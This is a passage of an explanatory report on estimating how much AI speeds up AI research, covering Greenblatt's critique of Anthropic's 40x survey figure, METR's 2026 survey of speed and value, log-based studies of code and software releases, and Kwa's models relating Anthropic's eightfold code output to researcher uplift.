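| 4x | 2.15x | 1.75x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2x |
| 40x | 7.6x | 5.4x |

By this formula, Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x would speed up progress by only about 18%, which is within the range Amodei gave in February for earlier models. A real 4x would bring Anthropic close to its threshold, and 40x would far exceed it.

He puts the exponent for labor at 0.55, and his uncertainty about that value does not remove the disagreement. Even with his low value of 0.3, a 40x labor acceleration would raise the overall pace to about 2.35x. The exponent would have to be about 0.25 for 40x to exactly double the pace. At that value, a 4x labor acceleration would raise the overall pace to only about 1.3x.

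Three other differences could help to explain Anthropic's estimate:

- The survey result may not measure serial labor acceleration at all. Redwood Research's critique accepts that Anthropic might simply expect progress to double by the time staff report 40x. The 40x would then be a reading on an uncertain scale, and Greenblatt asks Anthropic to say so if that is what it means.
- Computing power may limit research more strictly than his formula assumes. If labor can replace only a little computing power, researchers who become ever faster end up waiting for experiments. Greenblatt trusts the formula for increases of up to about 30x, so 40x is slightly outside that range.
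- Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Greenblatt's formula leaves this out, because it describes the pace at a single moment, but Anthropic mentions diminishing returns as a reason why doubling productivity would not double progress.

Anthropic did not state in the system card what value it had used for how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these matters. Greenblatt asks the company to publish its model, even informally, or to let a third party review it.

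The question was urgent because Anthropic's models had recently started improving faster. In a combined index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement leading up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where Anthropic divided the period. Apart from the conversion from productivity to progress, Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the rate of progress.

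First, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that they had made those advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details are confidential. It shared more of the details with external reviewers.

Second, the company investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each time the contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it followed up only on positive claims, so the check could reveal exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones.

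Anthropic's third reason was that any AI speedup in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so even if AI had caused the faster improvement, this would not implicate Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thinks this inference is backwards, because if weaker models had already accelerated research a great deal, a stronger one should accelerate it even more. He considers the mistake minor to moderate, and it matters only if AI did cause much of the faster improvement, which Anthropic denied.

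Later figures suggest that the 40x estimate was too high. By autumn 2026, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated their own productivity uplift at around 12x, and METR's best guess was that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. If both figures are roughly right, the pace came close to doubling with less than a third of the uplift Anthropic had said doubling would require. But METR's range of 1.3x to 3x is too wide to confirm this, and the 12x figure covers only employees with access to that model.

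## METR's 2026 survey of speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had noticed that people tend to think about speed when asked about productivity. It guesses that staff in Anthropic's surveys did the same, estimating how many hours their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they would never have done without it.

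### Who took part

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years, programming with AI for 19 months, and using coding agents for 7 months. About half lived in the US, and half regularly used Claude Code.

METR surveyed its own staff and recruited other participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its staff's professional contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, though the share was much higher among its staff and their contacts. METR warns that people who complete such a survey may have thought about the subject more than most, or have unusual views on using AI. It paid about 70% of respondents, an average of $200 each. Payment can attract people who don't care about the topic, but with such a low response rate,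 nobody knows how typical the answers are.

METR received answers from 359 people and removed 10 of them for poor data quality. It gave each response points for suspicious patterns and dropped any with more than five. The most common problem was shares of working time that totaled 150% or more, which added one point, or two if the total reached 300%. Claiming more experience with AI agents than with language models in general added three. A strong contradiction, such as one answer below 0.6x and another above 1.67x, added six, enough for removal. Only about a third of respondents had no points.

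Most of the main results hardly depend on where METR set the cut-off, but the median for speed can shift with it.

### Four questions about the same work

METR asked one question about speed and three about value. The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* prints the three value questions in full. They should get matching answers in simple cases.

| Question | What respondents estimate | Answer if AI doubles the value of their work |
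| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | How many times longer their tasks would take without AI | Depends on the tasks |
| Months | How many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's | 2 months |
| Copies | How many people with the same skills and knowledge, but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them | 2 people, or more if coordination takes time |
| Fraction | How much of their current value they could still produce if AI became unavailable | One half |

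In the speed question, respondents imagine doing the same tasks without AI. In the months question, they can imagine different tasks of equal total value, so they can leave out, for example, an unneeded dashboard. The copies question is an individual version of Greenblatt's parallel labor acceleration, since respondents imagine more people instead of more time. In the fraction question, the person and the working time stay the same and the output shrinks. Dividing 1 by the fraction gives the uplift, so someone who could still produce 80% of their current value has an uplift of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25x.

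One of the two columnists at the Financial Times tried the questions on himself. He guessed that without AI, a month's work would have taken him perhaps an extra week, or he could have delivered roughly 80% of the value in the same time. Both answers come to an uplift of about 1.25x. But he considered only three of the five extra days critical to the quality of his work, and thought readers might not have missed what he did in the other two. Counting only those three days, his uplift would be 1.15x for a month of 20 working days.

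### What people answered

The gap between 3x for speed and at most 2x for value is in the direction METR expected from task substitution. But METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger, because a single minor project can greatly increase a speed answer. In its example, an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a small website with AI, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up anything else, the week's work would have taken

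36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours

without AI, a speed uplift of 3.9x. The value of the week may have barely changed. Either fewer respondents do this kind of work than METR assumed, or many of them leave it out when they answer the speed question.

METR also asked one of the value questions about the past and the future. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. Respondents expected AI's benefit to grow more slowly over the next year than they remembered it growing over the past year. They gave all three answers at the same time, so the answers don't show a trend the way three yearly surveys would. Someone who believes AI has improved a lot may choose a low number for 2025 for that reason alone.

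People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger gains in value. According to the Financial Times, those who spent less of their time coding reported smaller gains. These differences may reflect how much AI actually helps each group, but people who believe that it helps them a lot will also tend to use it more.

### Why the value questions gave different answers

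METR wrote the months and fraction questions to be equivalent and was surprised that the answers differed meaningfully. The Financial Times reports averages of around 2x for the value questions overall and 1.6x for the fraction question, which had the lowest average of the three.

Diminishing returns could explain some of the difference, because people usually do their most valuable work first. Suppose that in a month without AI, a researcher could produce 70% of the value she produces in a month with it. If value rose in proportion to time, she would need 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 months to match her output with AI. If the remaining 30% is instead less important work that would take her another full month by hand, she would need 2 months. She could then truthfully report an uplift of 2x on the months question and 1.43x on the value question.

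The wording may also affect the answers. The fraction question is about losing AI now, when respondents would still have the code and tools that AI has already helped them build, while the months question is about having had no AI during the past month. The months question also requires an answer in units of time, which could lead people back to thinking about speed.

METR expected higher answers to the copies question than to the months question, because several people have to divide up the work and keep each other informed. But the answers were not clearly higher. Respondents may have paid little attention to coordination, or their work may be easy to divide. They also disagreed about which value question was the most intuitive, though the results are similar if METR uses each person's answer to the question they preferred.

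### Consistent answers can still be wrong

METR asked several questions about value, partly to check whether people's answers were consistent. The answers were moderately correlated, so people who gave a high number for one question tended to give high numbers for the others. This makes it unlikely that most people answered at random.

Agreement between a respondent's answers is little evidence about whether the numbers are too high. Suppose AI increases the value of someone's work by 1.2x, but they believe the increase is 1.8x. They could answer 1.8 months, 1.8 copies and 56%, which agree perfectly and are all wrong. If everyone in the survey exaggerated by the same factor, the correlations between the months and copies answers would be the same as if everyone were right. Respondents could also guess that METR would compare their answers, and adjust them to match.

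METR points out that the 1.3x that respondents recalled for March 2025 is close to the speedup of about 32% that developers in its first trial perceived at around that time. Speed and value were probably similar in that trial, since developers didn't seem to change which tasks they did. But the measured speed uplift was 0.84x, so the developers were slower with AI when they believed they were faster. The survey covers other people and other kinds of work, so AI may well have helped its respondents in March 2025, but the match with the developers' mistaken belief is no evidence that it did.

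Surveys have generally shown larger gains than experiments. This gap doesn't measure how much people exaggerate, because most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when AI had become much more capable. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that measured the same quantity for the same people with both a survey and a field experiment.

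### METR's own staff

METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup. METR offers four possible explanations:

- They know that developers in its first trial overestimated AI's benefit, and lower their own answers towards the true value.
- They give that finding too much weight and lower their answers too far.
- They do different kinds of work from other respondents.
- They have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI would help them most.

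METR weakly favors the first explanation, which would mean that most other respondents probably exaggerated. If the second is right, the staff's answers are the less accurate ones. Both explanations predict low answers from METR's staff, so only a separate measurement of the staff's output could show which is right.

Despite the low answers, AI seems to save METR's staff time on some tasks. In an analysis of transcripts from January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code sped up seven of its technical staff by a factor of about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they used it for. The analysis leaves out tasks they did without it, and its author believes their true productivity increase was substantially lower.

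### Seven claims of 10x or more

METR looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed an uplift of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it is confident that both overstated the gain, at least judging by that work. It was somewhat suspicious of two others because what they described did not fit its sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspects the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

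This is the survey's only comparison with actual work, and METR acknowledges that it left a lot of room for the researchers' own biases. The comparison also has little bearing on the medians, because seven people are 2% of the sample and the median would barely move if all of them had answered 3x instead. The other 98% may have exaggerated less or not at all.

METR considers it plausible that the true averages are this high, but thinks respondents may have given larger answers than they would have after more thought. The Financial Times goes further and describes the survey's estimates as upper bounds.

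### What people would pay to keep AI

The median respondent to METR's survey also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access to their AI tools for a month.

For someone who earns exactly the value of what they produce, this can be converted into an uplift. If losing AI would reduce their output by 29%, they would break even by giving up 29% of their pay, and their uplift would be

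1 / (1 − 0.29) ≈ 1.4x

That matches the lowest of the three value medians. At an uplift of 2x, the same person should be willing to give up half their salary.

METR finds the averages broadly consistent but considers the evidence weak. Employees don't usually lose pay in a month when they produce less, so most of the benefit of AI goes to their employer. An employee could therefore refuse to pay anything for a tool that doubles their output, or pay a lot for one that only makes the work more pleasant. Individual answers also varied enormously, and some people offered more than their estimated salary. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed the salaries from each person's employer and location, and METR only partially checked the guesses.

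### Advice for companies

METR recommends that AI companies run surveys like this one, define precisely what they want to estimate, and ask about value instead of speed, because value is closer to what an employee contributes to AI progress. They should also survey enough people, unlike Anthropic, which relied on fewer than 20 for some of its models. A larger sample reduces the influence of chance and of any one respondent, but it doesn't help if most people exaggerate in the same direction.

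METR also advises companies to ask managers or productivity researchers how much AI has raised the value of other employees' work. It expects their answers to be more grounded than self-assessments, because they are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI pays off. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, likewise suggests questioning managers and company leaders as well as employees. But people judging others' work would still have to imagine that work without AI. In METR's first trial, economists and machine-learning experts, who were also judging others' work, overestimated the benefit even more than the developers did.

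Anthropic was still using much simpler polls in the autumn. The 12x that its staff reported in October came from informal Slack polls and was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

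METR's value questions share that second limitation. They leave out research that AI does on its own and changes in how a company organises its work. The other columnist at the Financial Times doubts that individual productivity means much inside a company, since each person's value depends on what colleagues do with their work. She cites data from Faros, a software development platform, on 22,000 developers. In that data, more code was produced at the start of the process, but reviews and testing took longer, and there were three times as many incidents as when AI use was low.

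METR would also shorten its own survey, because many participants complained of fatigue. It would ask employers, who receive most of the benefit, what they would pay for AI, and ask workers about other useful tools for comparison. It also hopes to survey the same people again, so that in March 2027 it could compare their answers with the 2.5x they had predicted, though this would only compare one set of beliefs with another.

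METR suggests that a future version of the survey could ask respondents their price for giving up AI tools for a month, then take the tools away from some of them with a known probability. This would be a stronger test, because the chance of losing their tools would give people a reason to answer carefully. But METR may have trouble finding volunteers, since some developers refused to join its second trial even though only half of their tasks would have been without AI.

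## Three studies of code and conversation logs

Researchers who use telemetry still have to estimate what people would have produced without AI, and three recent studies do this in different ways. At one software company, pull requests per developer roughly doubled in a year, but it is uncertain how much of the rise was due to AI. On GitHub, developers who adopted AI tools changed far more code but published only modestly more software. Anthropic had a model read 100,000 conversations and estimate how much time Claude had saved, and its estimate was about 80%. None of these studies focused on AI research.

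### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

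After review, someone merges a pull request into the main version of the code, or closes it without using the changes. If a merged change causes problems, a developer can undo it with another pull request, called a revert.

Developers who were active in a given month opened an average of 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. These counts include unmerged requests. He and his colleagues describe the merge rate as roughly flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, which implies that merged requests per active developer rose about 1.95x. The company's own measure rose more, by 2.31x, because it also counts engineers in months when they opened no requests, and such months used to be more common. The company therefore just missed its target if measured by merged requests per active developer, but comfortably beat it by its own measure.

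A public target also gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the logs contain little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, though AI may write wordier code. New features and bug fixes rose faster than pull requests overall, but some of the extra fixes may repair AI's mistakes. Longer hours explain at most about a fifth of the gain that the researchers link to AI. He and colleagues consider these checks evidence against gaming, but say they do not show what the added code was worth.

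They read their estimates as an upper envelope, about as much as a software company could have hoped for at the time. The company was young and keen on AI, much of its code was new, and it set no limit on spending for AI tools. Its spending on Claude Code per active developer rose from $42 a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in code repositories created in 2022 or later, but by only about 12% in older ones, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down in large, mature projects. The upper limit applies only to the tools of that period, and a company with better models could exceed it.

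### What else changed when people adopted AI

The logs are strong evidence that pull requests roughly doubled. To find out how much AI contributed, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting an AI tool with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Chen and Stratton applied the same method, staggered difference-in-differences, to whole firms.

The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI raised a developer's output 1.46x by April 2026. An immediate jump on adoption accounts for about 1.12x, and the rest is a gain that grows as a developer accumulates AI-written code. This second part is much less certain, because developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written code, so high output could be a cause of heavy use as well as a result of it. They call this part an association and trust its direction more than its size.

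They also estimated a single average effect of adoption in several ways:

| Comparison | Effect on monthly pull requests |
| --- | --- |
| Developers before and after adoption, with one adjustment for the period after the mandate | 1.42x |
| The same, with a separate adjustment for each calendar month | 1.22x |
| Two methods that use only developers who have not yet adopted AI as controls | 1.14x and 1.18x, neither significant at the 5% level |

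The estimates in the last row are low because output rose steeply in early 2026 among adopters and non-adopters alike, and these methods attribute a shared rise to the time period rather than to AI. He and colleagues argue that this understates AI's effect. One reason to agree is that some of the comparison group seem to have used AI too. Of the 113 developers who never appeared in the tool logs, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as made by AI. But pressure from the mandate or changes to the review process could also have raised everyone's output, and one company's logs can't separate these causes.

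*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from an earlier period. People who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have used it privately or been unusually inactive, and either would have distorted a comparison within the same year. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's confidential records of who used Copilot. For example, it matches a developer who adopted a tool in September 2025 with one who had been similarly active up to the same week of September 2024, then compares how their output changed over the next 30 weeks.

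People also often try a new tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues therefore chose controls who had opened a pull request on the matching date, and repeated the analysis for two tools without AI. Activity jumped after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, or adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines. The increase faded for GitHub Pro but settled at 23% more commits for Docker, which may have caused some of that increase. For AI agents that work alongside a developer, the lasting increase was 109%, so busy periods are unlikely to explain most of it. The comparison could still be wrong if people who took up AI agents had bigger plans than those who took up Docker, or if something else raised activity between the two years.

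Randomized trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company provide a partial check on Demirer and colleagues' GitHub results for autocomplete. Commits rose 36% on GitHub and 14% in the trials, while pull requests rose 11% on GitHub and 26% in the trials. Demirer and colleagues consider their 36% increase consistent with the trials' 26% increase, but the first is for commits and the second is for pull requests. The trials were too imprecise to contradict the GitHub results or to do much to confirm them.

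The two log studies also give different explanations for why AI's effect grew. Demirer and colleagues followed the earliest adopters of Claude Code and found that the effect fell, levelled off, and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They attribute the growth mainly to better models, because users' learning alone would probably have produced steadier growth. The other study, by He and colleagues, links the growth to accumulated use. They tried to detect the effect of three model releases and, as a check, added an invented release date in August 2025. The invented date appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, though the check is imperfect because Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 4.1, that month. At the company they studied, better models, heavier use and other changes came at the same time, and heavier use may itself have been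 a response to better models.

### From more code to more software

Even when AI speeds up coding, people still have to check the code, combine it with other code and decide when it is ready to publish. Demirer and colleagues measured activity at each stage. The table covers weeks 21 to 30 after adoption for three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises as they work, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. A release is a numbered version of a program that its developers publish.

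| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | 1.3x |

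The paper's headline numbers, a 180% increase in coding activity (commits) and a 30% increase in releases, are sums of the increases for the three generations. For commits, 36%, 109% and 34% add up to about 180%. Demirer and colleagues did not follow one group of developers through all three generations, and the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted Copilot in 2022.

The percentages also average each developer's gain rather than measure the change in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Supervised agents likewise raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, compared with 62% among the most active quarter. The figures for releases cover a much smaller group, since Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for people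 who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. Among Claude Code users, that left about 2,800 developers, compared with 17,300 for commits. Part of the drop in percentage gains from commits to releases could therefore come from comparing different people.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. Suppose AI multiplies output at one stage by G and people put the same effort as before into the next stage. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, output at the next stage is multiplied by

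(0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight on output from the previous stage. The exponent −3 reflects a low elasticity of substitution (0.25), so extra code can do little to replace the human effort needed to check and assemble it. Autocomplete raises lines of code 3.28x. Applying the formula once gives 1.55x for files, close to the measured 1.51x, and applying it four more times gives 1.09x for releases. Unlimited code would also raise releases by about 1.09x, because at 3.28x the later stages already impose nearly all of the constraint.

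The close fit is weak evidence for the model, because its two values were chosen to match the same data. Supervised agents increase the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts from their effect on lines of code. For autonomous agents, only pull requests are well above the prediction. The researchers conclude that agents also help with the later stages, so less of the gain could be lost between code and releases as AI takes over more of the process.

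Review is one such later stage, and it was visibly strained at the company with the mandate. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1x while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5x. Automated review went from covering 19% of requests to 84%. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Requests labelled as made by AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision, after adjusting for their size.

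Reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But developers revert a change only when they notice a problem with it, and fewer people were now looking. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code would be to maintain. The stable merge rate is even weaker evidence of quality, because the company had changed how it decided what to merge.

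Demirer and colleagues also checked whether more software reached users. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions also rose, and a long decline in new apps on Google Play ended. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings for Apple and downloads for the others, did not increase in any of these stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

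This last step is the weakest evidence about AI, because there is no comparison group and nobody knows which apps AI helped to write. Use may be low because the new apps are poor or because people have limited time to find and use them. Low use also doesn't mean that a program is worthless to the person who wrote it. The data leave out software that companies build only for themselves, which includes most of the code for AI research. An AI company could similarly lose some of its coding gains if experiments have to wait for computing power or for someone to interpret the results, but the size of that loss can't be inferred from app store data.

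### A model's guess at the time without AI

Researchers can use a language model to estimate how long work would have taken without AI, instead of finding a comparison group. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) did this with 100,000 conversations from the company's chat service. For each one, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had spent with Claude. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%, a 5x speedup. Savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

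Anthropic tested how well Claude estimates the length of 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects, for which developers had recorded how long the work took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each task's title and description. On a logarithmic scale, its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own advance estimates. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. The test shows that Claude can roughly tell long software tasks from short ones, but doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged, so it cannot reveal whether the estimates are all too high or too low by the same factor. The test also did not measure time saved, since it did not compare work with and without AI, and it covered only one of the many occupations in the conversations.

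The transcripts end when the user stops typing to Claude. Anthropic instructed the model to allow for time spent reviewing answers or using them elsewhere, but its estimates of that time could only be guesses. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes in the chat and the user then spends 30 minutes checking and correcting the result, the saving is 47% and the speed uplift is 1.9x instead of 5x. Anthropic acknowledges that work outside the conversation would lower its figure, and notes that randomized trials have generally found smaller savings. The sample also contains only tasks that people chose to bring to Claude.

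METR's analysis of its own staff, which produced the range of 1.5x to 13x for seven people, adapted this method to coding agents.

| | Anthropic | METR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | 100,000 chats on many subjects | 5,305 Claude Code transcripts |
| Time without AI | A model's estimate for everything Claude did | A model's estimate for work that succeeded |
| Time with AI | A model's estimate | Ten-minute periods in which the person typed a message |
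| Check | 1,000 tasks with recorded times | 34 estimates by staff |

METR told its model to count zero time for failed or abandoned work, and for setting up agents, which nobody would do without AI. It measured the time with AI from the transcripts' timestamps rather than a model's guess. When someone ran several agents at once, METR counted each ten-minute period only once, so the method can capture gains from parallel work that METR's trials could miss. The person with the highest estimated speedup ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. But if a developer reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing, the method doesn't count that time, which makes the estimated speedup too high.

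The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the staff's, compared with Anthropic's 0.46, but METR's model had access to what happened in each session, including the code. The staff's figures were also estimates, mostly of their own work, so the check measures agreement between a model and people who could be wrong in the same direction. The model was typically within a factor of two or three of the staff and usually gave longer times. When METR asked several staff how much faster Claude Code had made their day's tasks, every answer was below the model's figure.

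Task substitution inflates these estimates further. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that about 47% of the estimated time without AI was for work that nobody would have done without it. Epoch AI had the same problem when it adapted METR's method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI warns that the gap between actual and estimated hours overstates the productivity gain, because some of the code would not have been worth writing by hand.

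Estimating the work's dollar value does not solve this problem. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated each task's value by comparing it with freelance job postings, and found that the typical task's value had risen by about 25% in seven months. Postings show what some client would pay for similar work, so when a researcher has Claude build a chart she would never have paid for, the estimate still includes the full freelance price.

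METR proposes testing the transcript method against a randomized trial. Researchers could apply the model to the sessions where participants used AI and check whether its estimate matches the speedup the trial measured. If it did, companies could use transcripts to track later changes more cheaply. But the test would have to use recent agents, and participants would still have to do part of the work without them.

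## Anthropic's code counts and automation index

In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day as they had before 2025, and Claude wrote most of them. In September the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. But Anthropic did not say until November that its overall pace of progress had doubled. These figures differ mostly because they measure different things, but some of the difference is probably due to error.

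### Eight times as many lines

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June. Claude's share was in the low single digits before the Claude Code preview was released in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged to production. The company considers its figure conservative because its system for tracing code to Claude has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from automatic generators rather than people.

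A share doesn't show whether anyone produces more, so Anthropic also counts the lines each contributor merges per day. The count stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 once Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer on their own. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, puts the count at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter.

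If a contributor now merges 8 times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times as much as the contributor used to merge in total. People at Anthropic are unlikely to write more code by hand than they did before AI, and one employee quoted in the article had not written any code for about five months. Much of that 20% probably comes from the gaps in tracing and the automatic generators, so Claude's true share may be well above 80%.

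Anthropic also describes the baseline inconsistently. The introduction to *When AI builds itself* compares current output with 2021–2025, but a later passage compares it with 2024. Output was flat until the end of 2024, so baselines of 2024 and 2021–2024 give the same result. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, because output had more than doubled by the end of that year. An 8x increase over 2021–2025 would therefore be more than 8x over 2024. Kwa takes the baseline to be 2021–2024, which fits the rest of the article.

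According to Kwa, Anthropic's chart defines an active contributor as anyone who has authored code in the past twelve months, which can include people outside research and engineering. The average therefore falls if sales staff begin to merge a few lines each, and rises if occasional contributors stop. Kwa thinks a change in who counts is unlikely to explain much of the 8x rise. The article refers to "the typical engineer", but the 8x is a mean. Nine engineers at 2x and one at 62x would also average 8x.

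Anthropic writes that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity rather than quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, unlike the software company that had set its engineers a target for pull requests. But some of the extra code is for work nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Although the fixes were useful, Anthropic would very probably not have assigned someone to them for that long.

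The evidence on code quality is mostly opinion. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before anyone can merge them. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website.

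### From code to research output

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about a researcher's total output. He estimates "researcher uplift", which is serial labor acceleration for Anthropic's researchers. His simplest model combines code with everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, running experiments and talking to colleagues:

Y = A^β × B^(1−β)

Y is the value of the research, A is the amount of code, B is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and the amount of other work stays the same, the uplift is

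U = M^β

Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that the people he asked found reasonable. The uplift is then 8^0.5, or 2.83x. METR used the same rule in its example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests.

This model fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists call that the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, a researcher can replace careful thought with more code, for instance by trying every option instead of working out which is best. When it is low, extra code is of little use without more thought to go with it. The simplest model corresponds to σ = 1. For other values, the uplift is

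U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where g is how many times as much code a researcher produces per hour of coding. Outsiders know neither σ nor g, but the two have to be consistent with the observed 8x:

M = g × (share of time spent coding now / share before AI)

Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most value from it, so each value of σ implies a particular g and a particular division of the working week.

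| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 0.7 | 12.5x | 32% | 2.80x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

At σ = 0.5, researchers quickly have as much code as they can use, so they cut coding from half of their time to 17% and spend about two-thirds more time on other work. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must code 23 times as fast with AI. At σ = 2, code is a good replacement for other work, so they spend most of their time coding, and a 4.8x speedup is enough to explain the same output. The uplift is almost the same in both cases because extra code is worth less at σ = 0.5, which offsets the larger coding speedup.

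Kwa also derives an approximation for values of σ near 1:

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² / 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

For M = 8, ln M is 2.08, so the term in square brackets is 2.16 − 2.08 = 0.08. Multiplied by 0.25, this gives 0.02, so raising σ by 1 increases the uplift by only about 2%. The term in brackets is exactly zero when M is e², or about 7.39. Kwa acknowledges that the stability is a coincidence, which arises because Anthropic's figure is so close to 7.39. If code output had risen 20x, raising σ from 1 to 2 would increase the uplift by about a third.

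The eightfold rise in code also puts a lower limit on σ. If every unit of other work needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only free the half of the week that researchers used to spend coding, so they could do twice as much other work and would need only twice as much code. At σ = 0.3, an eightfold rise would require people to code 114 times as fast and spend 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

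The result is much more sensitive to β. In the simplest model, 8x as much code gives an uplift of 1.87x if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, and 4.29x if they spent 70%. Kwa says he is very uncertain about this share and that a fuller analysis should vary it. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by finding out how its staff divided their time before 2025.

Kwa's second model drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. Researchers write both low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, and high-stakes code, such as the script for a large training run, and AI helps far more with the first kind. If each kind took half of their coding time before AI, they now write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.49x. Across the splits he considers plausible, the uplift is between 2.33x and 2.66x.

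### How much of the new code counts?

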